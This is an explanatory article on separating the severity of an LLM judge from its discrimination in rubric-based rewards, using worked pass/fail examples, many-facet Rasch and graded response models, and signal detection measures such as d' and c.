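# Telling a Harsher AI Judge from a More Discriminating One in Model-Graded Rewards

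## What it means for a judge to be harsh or discriminating

A language-model judge is a language model that grades another model's output. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI coach for dental hygiene, describes it as a model prompted with criteria or a rubric to apply to that output. The same model can give the same answer a different grade if the prompt or rubric changes, so the judge is the combination of model, prompt and rubric. Judges are cheaper and faster than human graders, and developers use their grades to compare models and, increasingly, to train them.

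*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of criteria that describes different levels of performance. Some rubrics are generic ("the response is concise") and others are written for a single question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. Each rubric had 7 to 20 items, each labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. A pitfall item might be whether the response avoids misinformation. The paper computes a score from a rubric in two ways. In one, the judge answers yes or no on every item, and the score is the weighted share of items the response meets. In the other, the judge gets the whole rubric at once and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, which is rescaled to between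 0 and 1.

That number can serve as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer and assign the reward. Medical advice needs a judge because no program can check whether it is complete and safe. In the training runs of Gunjal and colleagues, the model wrote 16 responses to each question, a small OpenAI model scored each one against the rubric, and the algorithm used those scores to update the model. The scores the algorithm receives are called the reward signal.

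Large developers work this way too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese model, describes rubric-guided training for tasks that are hard to verify, in which the model being trained also acts as the judge. The choice of judge matters a good deal. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model under five judging models and kept the rubrics fixed. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, against 0.257 for the untrained one. The difference between the best and worst judges (0.043) was about as large as the gain from training with the worst judge (0.039).

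### Severity and discrimination

Judges can differ in two ways that average scores do not separate. One is severity, or harshness, which is a tendency to score low regardless of the quality of the response. Its opposite is leniency. The terms come from research on human graders. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, point out that two models of identical quality can receive different ratings because one was assigned a harsher rater. Severity has no natural zero, so researchers have to choose a reference point. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, used the average of two trained human raters and counted a judge as severe when it scored below that average.

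The other is discrimination, meaning how strongly a judge's scores separate better responses from worse ones. A judge that gives everything 3 out of 10 is severe but has no discrimination. For judges that only accept or reject, *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes discrimination as the distance the judge perceives between flawed and sound work. Severity then depends on where the judge sets its threshold, the line between accepting and rejecting.

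Suppose experts have sorted 200 responses into 100 sound ones and 100 flawed ones, and three judges each pass or fail every response. A judge makes a wrong rejection when it fails a sound response, and a wrong acceptance when it passes a flawed one.

| Judge | Sound responses passed | Flawed responses passed | Total passed | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 140 | 10 | 50 |
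| B | 67 | 20 | 87 | 33 | 20 |
| C | 80 | 7 | 87 | 20 | 7 |

A developer starts with judge A, rewrites the prompt, and sees the number of passes fall from 140 to 87. The new judge could be either B or C. Both give 87 passes, so you can't tell them apart by average score.

Yet they are very different judges. Suppose judge A ranks all 200 responses from least to most convincing and passes everything above a cut-off. Sound responses are mostly towards the top, but the two groups overlap a lot. If the cut-off rises and the order stays the same, the judge stops passing 30 flawed responses and, because sound ones are mixed in among them, 23 sound ones as well. The result is judge B, which is no better than A at telling sound responses from flawed ones (the signal detection measure d' is the same for both).

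Judge C must rank the responses better than judge A does, because no cut-off on A's ranking would reproduce C's results. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a cut-off strict enough for A to pass only 7 flawed responses would let it pass about 42 sound ones, while C passes 80.

A passes 40 more sound responses than flawed ones, and B passes 47 more. This gap, known as Youden's J, is slightly larger for B, but such a small difference is weak evidence that B is more discriminating. The gap changes when the cut-off moves, even if the judge still ranks the responses in the same order, and it falls to zero for a judge that passes everything or fails everything.

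### Why results on flawed responses alone mislead

Developers who doubt a judge tend to collect bad answers that it passed and check whether a new prompt catches them. Catching more of these answers doesn't show that the new judge is more discriminating, since a judge that failed every response would catch them all. In the example, A catches 50 of the 100 flawed responses, B catches 80 and C catches 93, so both new judges look better than A on this test.

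Chen and colleagues found a case where testing judges only on flawed recommendations would have missed a problem. They gave five judges restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke one of the user's requirements, together with customer reviews that exposed the error. Then they attached increasingly long and thorough-sounding accounts of how the assistant had checked its work. When the reviews weren't tagged with the restaurant they described, the judges rejected about 99% of the flawed recommendations with no account attached and 100% with the most elaborate one, but the share of correct recommendations they wrongly rejected rose from 39% to 60%.

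Comparing the judges only on sound responses is also misleading. C wrongly rejects 20 of them and A only 10, so C looks worse than A even though it is the best judge of the three.

Overall accuracy does use both groups, but it mixes severity and discrimination into one figure. In the example, A gives the right verdict 70% of the time, B 73.5% and C 86.5%, so accuracy rises from A to B although only the threshold has moved. Accuracy also depends on how many responses in the batch are flawed. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used data in which only about 7.5% of the items were invalid. If the three judges kept their pass rates for each group on a batch like that, A would be right 87% of the time, C 81% and B 68%. The most lenient judge would score highest because it passes almost everything and almost everything is sound.

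Jain and colleagues had 14 models, the newest of them from 2025, check feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Most of these judges were more lenient than judge A: they typically passed over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also passed the least valid feedback, 83.8%. A stricter threshold, rather than better discrimination, could account for the whole difference, because a judge that passed exactly 96% of the valid feedback and rejected exactly 25% of the invalid feedback would have practically the same d' as Gemini.

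A developer therefore needs separate figures for the judge's record on sound responses and on flawed ones. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly advises testing agents on cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not, because one-sided tests lead to one-sided optimization. The obstacle is the labour required, since somebody has to establish which responses are sound. Labelling the feedback from five models took Jain and colleagues an estimated 200 person-hours. Few researchers do this work. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, cite an analysis of language-processing papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge explicitly checked it against human judgment.

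### Graded scores, pass/fail verdicts and trusted rankings

The judges discussed so far only pass or fail responses, but many judges give a graded score instead, such as 7 out of 10. Microsoft's grading tools include both kinds. One grader sorts a text into categories and returns a pass or a fail, and the other returns a number between 0 and 1. A more severe judge passes fewer responses or gives a lower average score, depending on the format.

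When a judge gives graded scores, a trusted ranking of responses can replace labels that mark each response as sound or flawed. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a fine-tuning service that the company is now retiring, recommends checking that the judge's scores put answers in the same order as human experts did. The check works because severity alone doesn't change the ranking. If a judge starts taking two points off every answer, the order stays the same, at least until scores pile up at the bottom of the scale and become ties.

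Gunjal and colleagues tested judges on roughly 3,000 HealthBench prompts. They paired an answer that practitioners had approved with an altered copy and counted how often a judge scored the approved answer higher. Judges of every size did better when they had the rubric for the question, and the small ones improved most. An across-the-board drop in scores could not have produced this improvement, so it is evidence of better discrimination.

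Graded scores can also be high while barely separating better responses from worse ones. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts, each with two responses, one of which people or a stronger model had preferred. The preferred responses often scored above 8 out of 10, but the others scored only slightly lower, and ties were frequent. Telling the judges to be tougher might lower the average scores to 5 without widening the gap.

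Developers disagree about whether a smooth score or a pass/fail mark makes the better reward. OpenAI recommends a smooth score, because partial credit shows the training algorithm which small changes help. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes the opposite choice for a model trained to write research reports. The judges marked each rubric item on three levels, but both judges and human experts agreed least about the middle one, "partially satisfied", so the developers collapsed the three levels into two and called this "Strict Reward Mapping". When such a conversion counts partial success as failure, the average reward falls even though the judges' assessments are the same.

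### Why lower scores are easy to misread

If a developer adds two paragraphs to the judge's prompt about checking every claim and the scores drop, the judge may be finding flaws that it used to miss, or it may have become stricter without becoming more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models mark answers to very hard exam questions and found that more detailed prompts made the judges stricter but hardly changed their accuracy. Wrong acceptances made up 81.3% of the judges' errors under the shortest prompt and 52.4% under the longest. The judges were right about 96.5% of the time overall, so this shift involves a small share of their verdicts. The mix of mistakes changed, which is little evidence of a change in skill.

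When grades are used to evaluate a model, misreading them leads to a wrong report. For example, a model whose pass rate falls from 70% under judge A to 43.5% under judge B has not become worse. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that severity matters when the score itself is used, as it is here, but could not show that severity changes which judge agrees best with human raters.

When the grades serve as rewards, the misreading affects the trained model. Moving from A to C takes the reward away from 43 flawed responses and 10 sound ones, while moving from A to B takes it away from 30 flawed responses and 23 sound ones. B's extra severity does help somewhat, since 77% of the responses it rewards are sound, compared with 64% for A and 92% for C. But B also gives a third of the sound responses the same zero as the flawed ones, and the training algorithm can't tell that those zeros are mistakes. With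 graded scores, the added harshness may have no benefit, because common training methods compare each response with others to the same prompt (the group-relative advantage), and a deduction that applies equally to all of them cancels out.

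## Rating models with separate severity and discrimination parameters

In large essay exams, each essay goes to only one or two of many graders, so researchers in educational measurement built statistical models that estimate each grader's severity and correct the marks for it. The same models work for language-model judges, where the two "graders" can be the old and new versions of a judge's prompt. The best-known model has a parameter for severity but none for discrimination, so a developer who wants to tell the two apart needs an extended version.

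### The many-facet Rasch model

In 1960 Georg Rasch explained success on a test question with two quantities, the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Linacre's doctoral dissertation, *Many-faceted Rasch measurement* (1989), extended the idea to any number of "facets", including the people who grade. *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* (Linacre, Wright and Lunz, 1990) presented the version with a term for judge severity.

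The model's unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. A judge that passes a response 73% of the time has odds of about 2.7 to 1, which is 1 logit. Zero logits is an even chance, 2 logits is 88%, and −1 logit is 27%. For a judge that only passes or fails responses, the model is a subtraction:

log-odds of a pass = quality − severity − criterion difficulty

One more logit of severity has exactly the same effect as one logit less of quality. For a graded scale, the model applies the subtraction to each step between neighbouring scores:

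ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − β − τₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability of score k, θ is the quality of the response, α is the severity of the judge, β is the difficulty of the criterion, and τₖ is the threshold for moving from score k−1 to score k.

The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a chapter by the language-testing researcher Thomas Eckes, applies this formula to a German exam for foreign students. Eighteen trained raters scored essays on three criteria, using a four-level scale numbered 2 to 5. Their severities ran from −2.24 logits (most lenient) to 2.40 (harshest). The chapter's thresholds between levels are roughly −3.6, −0.1 and 3.7. With those thresholds, if an essay has a quality of 2 logits and the criterion is of average difficulty, the harshest rater would give it a 3 about 55% of the time and a 4 about 42%. The most lenient would give it a 5 about 63% of the time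 and a 4 about 37%.

Average scores can also hide differences in severity. In the exam, Rater 14 was nearly 3 logits more severe than Rater 10, but their average scores were almost the same (3.45 and 3.48) because Rater 14 had received better essays. The chapter corrects for this with a "fair average", the mean score each rater would have given to an average essay, which is 3.94 for Rater 10 and 3.15 for Rater 14. A developer who runs the old judge prompt on last month's outputs and the new one on this month's can be misled in the same way, because the two sets of outputs may differ in quality.

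### How shared responses identify severity

Two judges' severity can be compared by having both score the same responses. When they score one response on one criterion, subtracting one judge's log-odds from the other's cancels the response's quality and the criterion's difficulty, leaving only the difference in severity. One response gives a very noisy estimate, so in practice the model pools many.

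In a fully crossed design, every rater scores everything. The Council of Europe chapter calls this the best design for measurement but rarely, if ever, practical with human raters. With a language model, it takes one more run over the same responses. When full crossing is too expensive, the rating model still works if a chain of shared responses links all the raters. In one of the chapter's illustrations, four raters divide up ten examinees and share only one, which is enough to put all four raters on one scale. In another, the raters produce more scores overall, but Raters 1 and 2 share no examinee with Raters 3 and 4, so nobody can tell whether Rater 1 is harsher than Rater 3 or merely had weaker examinees. The German exam relied on Rater 06 for its links. Rater 06 scored two essays from each colleague's pile, and without those scores the panel would have split into three groups that could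 not be compared.

Linacre also suggested to Eckes that if a rater changes after retraining, an analyst could enter them as two raters, one before and one after. The same method suits a judge whose prompt has changed.

### Why the scale needs an anchor

When judges score the same responses, the model can estimate how much their severities differ, but not the absolute level of severity. Adding 1 logit to the quality of every response and the severity of every judge leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Eckes set the average severity of the raters to zero, a common choice, so a severity of 1 means one logit harsher than the panel's average.

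This convention can hide a change in the judges' overall severity. If a developer makes every judge in a panel one logit harsher and refits the rating model, the judges' average severity is still fixed at zero, so the estimated quality of the responses falls by one logit instead. The trained model then appears to have gotten worse.

To prevent this, the analyst anchors the scale by fixing the quality of some responses at values from an earlier, trusted analysis. Any general change in strictness then has to show up as severity. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, did this with nine language models that labelled hate speech. They fixed the comments' scores and the difficulty of the survey questions at values from a scale that 11,143 human annotators had helped to build, and estimated only the remaining parameters from the language models' answers. They also fitted a scale to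 the language models alone. Its zero point differs from that of the human scale, so a 2 doesn't mean the same on both. After lining up the scales at one question, they could compare only distances, such as the gap between two survey questions.

### One discrimination for every judge

In the many-facet model, increasing a response's quality from −1 to +1 raises the log-odds of a pass by 2 for every judge, harsh or lenient. So if a new prompt helps a judge separate responses at these two levels, no parameter can represent the improvement, which shows up only as a mismatch between the model's predicted scores and the judge's actual scores.

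Analysts measure this mismatch with two fit statistics. For each score, they take the difference from the predicted score, divide it by the predicted standard deviation, and square the result. Outfit is the plain average of these squares for one rater. Infit is a weighted average that gives less weight to surprising scores on very strong or very weak responses. Both should be close to 1. Values above 1 mean the rater's scores are noisier than predicted, and values below 1 mean they are more regular.

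Infit and outfit change less with a judge's discrimination than one might hope. Suppose that anchors fix two responses at +1 and −1, and that a judge with zero severity discriminates twice as strongly as the model assumes. The formulas then give an expected infit and outfit of about 0.65. For a judge with half the assumed discrimination, both are about 1.26. The Council of Europe chapter reports Linacre's rule of thumb that anything between 0.5 and 1.5 is acceptable, so both judges would pass. Other researchers prefer a narrower range of 0.7 to 1.3, under which only the sharper judge would count as a poor fit.

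A low fit value can also come from causes other than better discrimination, such as a cautious rater who gives middling scores to everything, or two insecure raters who consult each other. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) discusses another cause, the halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay influences the scores on every criterion. The halo effect pushes fit statistics below 1 if the criteria are about equally difficult, and above 1 if their difficulties vary a lot. An analyst can use fit statistics to identify a judge that deserves a closer look, but not to determine whether the judge has become more discriminating.

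Supporters of Rasch models think it is worth keeping a single discrimination value for all judges because it makes comparisons simple: if judge A is harsher than judge B, A is harsher on every response. Under the model, a response's total score is also enough to estimate its quality, provided that the same judges scored every response on the same criteria. Sachdeva and Boudol work in this tradition, in which researchers treat a poor fit as information about the raters or the questions, not as a reason to change the model. That is sensible for an exam board, which wants interchangeable raters and can retrain or drop those who don't fit. But a developer comparing two judge prompts wants to know whether discrimination changed, and a model that holds it constant can't estimate the difference.

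### Adding a slope

The remedy is to multiply the difference between quality and severity by a number that belongs to the judge, called its slope. Leaving criterion difficulty aside:

log-odds of a pass = slope × (quality − severity)

A larger slope makes the chance of a pass rise faster with quality. For example, a strong response might have a quality of +1 and a weak one a quality of −1.

| Judge | Severity | Slope | Chance of passing the strong response | Chance of passing the weak response |
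|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Harsher | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| More discriminating | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The harsher judge and the more discriminating one treat the weak response the same way and differ only on the strong one. Out of 25 strong responses like it, the harsher judge would pass 12 or 13 and the more discriminating judge about 22.

Pass rates on two responses of known quality are enough to calculate a judge's slope and severity. If the qualities are 1 and −1, pass rates of 0.88 and 0.12 are +2 and −2 logits, a difference of 4 logits over 2 units of quality, so the slope is 2. The severity is the quality at which the judge passes a response half the time, which is 0 here. Pass rates of 0.50 and 0.12 are 0 and −2 logits, so the slope is 1 and the severity is 1.

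In a batch where 80% of the responses are weak and 20% are strong, the original judge passes 36% and the more discriminating one passes 27%, although both have the same severity.

With a slope, which judge is harsher can depend on the response, a drawback that Rasch's supporters warn about. Here, the more discriminating judge is tougher than the original judge on the weak response and easier on the strong one. The slope also needs an anchor, because doubling every judge's slope and halving the distances between all the qualities and severities leaves the predictions unchanged. Two anchor responses of different quality are enough to fix both the zero point and the unit.

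For graded scores, the generalized partial credit model, which the Council of Europe chapter recommends for estimating discrimination directly, multiplies the many-facet formula for neighbouring scores by a slope. The graded response model, which the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, works with the chance of reaching a given score or higher:

log-odds of scoring k or more = slope × (quality − thresholdₖ)

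In this model severity isn't a separate number. A judge becomes harsher when all its thresholds move up together.

Two other families of models address a different problem. When the many-facet model is used to measure a writer's ability, it counts every extra rating as fresh evidence, so fifty ratings of a single essay seem to measure that ability very precisely. The hierarchical rater model of Richard Patz and colleagues avoids this by assuming that each response has an ideal score. Each rater's score differs from the ideal score by a constant shift, which is the rater's severity, and by random scatter, which is smaller for raters who discriminate better. Lawrence DeCarlo's signal detection model replaces the shift and scatter with how far apart the rater perceives neighbouring ideal scores to be and where the rater places the thresholds between them.

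### A graded response study of prompt variants

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fitted a graded response model to seven judges, all models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They treated each of four versions of a prompt as a separate rater: the original, one with typos in five prominent words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. Each version had its own slope and thresholds, but the quality of each response was the same for all four. For yes-or-no criteria, they used the two-category equivalent of the graded response model. The judges scored news summaries, replies in a dialogue, answers to user requests, and AI-generated or AI-edited images.

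The study draws four measures from the fitted model:

| Measure | How it works | Desired value |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt consistency | Takes the spread in estimated quality among responses with the same score, and computes how much this spread varies between prompt versions | Below 0.10 |
| Marginal reliability | The share of the variation in estimated quality that is not estimation error | Above 0.70 |
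| Discrimination breadth ratio | The gap in estimated quality between responses with the top score and those with the bottom score, divided by the same gap for human raters | Near 1 |
| Wasserstein distance | How far the judge's distribution of quality estimates would have to move to match the human one | Near 0 |

No judge met the first two standards on every criterion. On text, larger models tended to be more consistent. The prompt-consistency figure for the fluency of summaries, where lower is better, was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Judges were less consistent on images, with values from 0.16 to 1.32, but their marginal reliability there was still high, between 0.80 and 0.96. Marginal reliability was lowest for whether a dialogue reply was understandable, where every judge fell between 0.34 and 0.53.

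Choi and colleagues then rewrote the dialogue prompt with longer definitions of each criterion and, in one version, asked the judges to reason before scoring. They conclude that detailed instructions make a judge less sensitive to wording but do little to improve its ability to discriminate, though their results are more mixed. On naturalness, GPT-4o's prompt-consistency figure improved from 0.28 to 0.10 with the longer definitions and to 0.01 with reasoning added, and its reliability rose from 0.57 to 0.85. GPT-4o-mini's consistency on the same criterion worsened from 0.11 to 0.47. Moving from a three-point to a five-point scale had a clearer effect, with reliability for naturalness above 0.90 for all seven judges. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

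The "quality" in this study's model is whatever the four versions of one judge's prompt have in common, so a judge can be highly reliable without recognizing good work. For example, a judge that always preferred longer answers could have a steep slope and excellent reliability. The image results show how much reliability can differ from agreement with human scores, since the correlations between the judges' scores and the human scores ranged from −0.25 to 0.22.

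The comparison with humans has a related weakness. The breadth ratio was above 1 in nearly every case and reached 4.40 for one image criterion. The paper interprets this as judges spreading quality more widely than people do. But the model assumes the same overall spread of quality in every fit, so a judge that rarely gives the top or bottom score will also get a high ratio, because only extreme responses receive those scores. The paper also suggests that a ratio near 1 with a large Wasserstein distance points to a judge that is systematically stricter or more lenient than humans. That is doubtful if the judges and the humans were fitted separately, as the description implies. The model assumes an average quality of zero in each fit, so without an anchor, a uniformly harsh judge would have higher thresholds but almost the same distribution of quality.

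Choi and colleagues warn that two judges' slopes and thresholds aren't comparable when one judge leaves some scores unused. Suppose two judges have a five-point scale, and one uses all five points while the other gives only 3, 4 and 5. The model estimates four thresholds for the first judge and only two for the second. For this reason, the paper compares estimates of quality and doesn't report slopes or thresholds. The problem is likely to be worst with harsh prompts. If a judge stops giving 5s after being told to be strict, it loses a threshold, and a developer can no longer compare its parameters with the old ones to see what the prompt changed. The study provides a method for separating severity from discrimination, but none of its prompt variants asked the judge to be stricter.

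### A strict rubric without its own slope

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, included a strict rubric. Five judges compared pairs of answers from two benchmarks, one with 419 pairs and one with 200. The standard rubric required judges to choose the better or correct answer, and the strict one added that an answer with "any material factual or instruction-following error should lose". A third rubric required them to check the evidence before choosing. Each judge saw every pair in both orders under all three rubrics, for a total of six conditions.

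Their model works with the probability that a judge assigns to its verdict:

log-odds that answer A wins = slope × preference + judge's lean + effect of the condition

The preference is the direction and strength of the panel's shared opinion about a pair. The lean is a judge's general tendency to choose answer A. The effect of the condition has a part shared by all judges and a part specific to each judge. Each judge has its own slope, which is the same under all six conditions.

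That last feature means the model can't show that the strict rubric improved discrimination. If the rubric made a judge twice as sure of its correct choices, the log-odds of choosing A would go from +1 to +2 where A is better, and from −1 to −2 where B is better. The model adds the condition's effect to every pair as a constant, so it can't raise one figure and lower the other. If the benchmark has equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the best estimate of that constant is zero. The judge's overall slope would rise somewhat, because it averages over all six conditions, and the rest of the improvement would be counted as unexplained error.

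This model also leaves out severity, because the judges choose between two answers. A judge that would score both low still has to pick one, so its harshness cancels out. The lean in this model is a preference for answer A.

None of this was a flaw for the paper's purpose, which was to flag panel verdicts that people should review. Its risk score combines uncertainty, disagreement between judges and, where available, sensitivity to changes in the conditions. Averaged over five benchmarks, the panel's majority was wrong on 14.7% of verdicts in the half that this score rated safest, compared with 17.4% in the half that the best alternative method rated safest. Every judge scored every pair under every rubric, so Ba and colleagues have the data to fit a separate slope for the strict rubric. But a judge whose slope rose under that rubric would be following the panel's opinion more closely, and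 the panel's majority vote was wrong 37% of the time on the larger of the two benchmarks.

### Range compression and category-specific severity

Even when the model includes a slope, two habits in how judges use a scale can look like changes in discrimination. One is range compression, also called central tendency, where a judge gives nearly everything a middling score. For example, suppose three judges score from 1 to 5, and they rate the same strong and weak responses as before, at +1 and −1.

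| Judge | Slope | Thresholds | Average score, strong | Average score, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full range | 2 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 3.95 | 2.05 |
| Compressed range | 2 | −3, −1.5, 1.5, 3 | 3.28 | 2.72 |
| Poor discrimination | 0.29 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 3.28 | 2.72 |

The gap between the strong and weak responses shrinks from 1.9 points to less than 0.6 for both of the other judges, and their averages are the same to two decimal places. But their individual scores are very different. The compressed judge gives the strong response a 3 or a 4 about 97% of the time. The poor discriminator gives it a 5 nearly half the time and a 1 about a third of the time. An analyst can't tell these two judges apart from the gap between the averages, and has to look at how much the scores vary among responses of similar quality.

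The reverse mistake is just as easy. If a developer tells the compressed judge to use the whole scale, the gap can triple without any change in the slope. The scores become more informative because the judge no longer gives both strong and weak responses a 3, but its assessment of the responses hasn't improved.

The other habit is category-specific severity, which means being harsh at one step of the scale and normal elsewhere. Suppose the full-range judge becomes stricter only about what deserves a 2 instead of a 1, raising that threshold from −1.5 to −0.6. The weak response loses about 0.4 points on average and the strong one almost nothing, so the gap between them grows from 1.9 to 2.3 points. This looks like better discrimination, but only one threshold has moved. Extra strictness about the top score narrows the gap because it lowers the scores of strong responses most.

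Human raters do this too. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, a 2026 conference paper, added a term to the many-facet model for each rater's severity at each threshold. The extended model fitted a set of essay ratings better than the standard one, and the differences affected who passed. Leaving the term out also biased the estimates of overall severity.

Judges can agree with each other even when a question's thresholds are badly placed. In the hate speech study, Sachdeva and Boudol found that the thresholds for the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were out of order. Some steps to a more severe answer took less hatefulness than the step before. Yet the language models agreed well on the violence question (0.758 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

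A rater's severity can also vary between criteria. The Council of Europe chapter's model predicted scores on the German exam from each rater's overall severity, but for 10 of the 54 combinations of rater and criterion, the actual scores were clearly higher or lower. Some raters were harsh on one criterion and lenient on another. An AI judge scoring a 20-item rubric could easily do the same.

A model that gives each judge its own slope and thresholds can separate all of these effects, but it needs a lot of data. The chapter cites Linacre's advice to have at least 30 observations for each rater and at least 10 for each score on the scale. If a judge gives a score of 1 to only 2% of responses, it has to grade about 500 responses to produce 10 scores of 1.

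## Signal detection measures for pass/fail verdicts

A judge that only passes or fails responses is easier to analyse. If experts have sorted the responses into sound and flawed ones, the judge's pass rates on the two groups give a first estimate of both its severity and its discrimination. The method comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to study tasks like hearing a faint tone in noise. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) mention a study in which different definitions of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones. Giving jurors a different definition resembles changing an AI judge's prompt.

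### Two distributions and a threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that every response gives the judge some amount of evidence of a flaw. Flawed responses give more on average, but a subtle mistake may give little and a correct but unusual answer may give a lot. A graph of the amounts would show two overlapping bell curves, one for sound responses and one for flawed ones. The judge rejects any response with more evidence than its threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the judge more severe, while better discrimination requires curves that overlap less.

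Here the flaw is the signal and a rejection is the positive verdict. H is the share of flawed responses that the judge rejects, and F is the share of sound responses that it rejects. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.10) is −1.28. The two measures are:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The measure d' is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. It is 0 for a judge that can't tell flawed responses from sound ones. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the averages to the threshold. When c is 0, the judge rejects sound responses as often as it accepts flawed ones. The judge is lenient if c is positive and severe if c is negative. Some papers treat a pass as the positive verdict, which leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

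### The measures for judges A, B and C

The last row of this table shows judge B at a still higher severity, where it passes only 29 sound responses and 3 flawed ones.

| Judge | H | F | d' | c | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | +0.64 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.28 | −0.20 | 0.47 | 0.735 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.20 | 2.32 | −0.32 | 0.73 | 0.865 |
| B, more severe | 0.97 | 0.71 | 1.33 | −1.22 | 0.26 | 0.63 |

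For judge A, z(H) is 0 and z(F) is −1.28, so d' is 1.28. For judge B, they are 0.84 and −0.44, which gives the same d'. A and B differ only in their thresholds, which are 0.84 standard deviations apart. Judge C's d' is about one standard deviation higher than theirs.

Judge C is slightly more severe than B as measured by c, yet it wrongly rejects fewer sound responses. This is because c measures the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the curves, and C's curves are further apart. Measured from the average sound response instead, the threshold is at 1.28 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.84 for C.

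A different set of test responses can also change c. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, warn that c depends on a benchmark's mix of examples and isn't comparable across benchmarks. If the flawed responses in judge A's test had more obvious flaws, averaging 2.5 standard deviations above the sound responses instead of 1.28, judge A's c would drop from 0.64 to 0.03 with the threshold in the same place. Comparing two prompts by c therefore requires testing both on the same responses.

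### Scores that rise or fall with severity alone

J is slightly higher for B than for A, but it falls to 0.26 when B becomes more severe, even though d' hardly changes. For a given d', J is highest when c is 0. With a d' of 1.28 the maximum is 0.48, so B's J was already close to the maximum and any further severity would lower it. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed responses rejected and the share of sound responses passed, equals (J + 1)/2, so it rises and falls with J. It equals ordinary accuracy here because the two groups are the same size.

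F1, another common score, combines the share of positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives that the judge finds, so it depends on which verdict counts as positive. F1 rises from 0.63 for A to 0.75 for B if a rejection counts as positive, but falls from 0.75 to 0.72 on the same verdicts if a pass does.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had AI judges look for mistakes in mathematical solutions, sometimes after showing them a completed check and repair of a different solution. This context lowered Ministral-3-14B's rejection rate from 96.9% to 95.7% for flawed solutions and from 69.1% to 62.6% for sound ones, which raised its balanced accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. These rates give a d' of 1.37 without the context and 1.40 with it, while c moves from −1.18 to −1.02. Nearly all of the gain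 in balanced accuracy therefore comes from a very severe judge becoming slightly less severe.

Two models can also reach nearly the same balanced accuracy with opposite faults. Dong and colleagues describe a test of whether models call an external tool at the right times, on which gemma-2-9b scored 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

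In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) nevertheless recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy when the judges will be used to compare models. If a share x of a model's responses is flawed, the judge rejects a share H × x + F × (1 − x) of all the model's responses. So when the true flaw rates of two models differ by 10 percentage points, the judge's rejection rates differ by 10 × J points, which is 4 points for judge A, 4.7 for B and 7.3 for C. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that ranked models best 75% of the time, compared with 67.5% when choosing by accuracy and 62% when choosing by F1.

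This is a good reason to care about J, but J measures a judge's usefulness at its present threshold. In one of the paper's examples, two judges that look for safety violations have J values of 0.61 and 0.49. The published figures give d' values of 1.76 and 1.60, a gap well within sampling error because the data contained only 83 violations. Under the theory's assumptions, the judge with the lower J could reach about 0.58 if its threshold were moved to where c is 0. There is therefore little reason to prefer either judge unless the thresholds can't be adjusted, in which case the one with the higher J is the better choice.

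### ROC curves and the area under them

If a judge gives graded scores, a developer can see which responses it would pass at several thresholds. Suppose a judge scores the same 200 responses from 1 (worst) to 4.

| Score | Flawed responses | Sound responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 38 |
| 4 | 3 | 29 |

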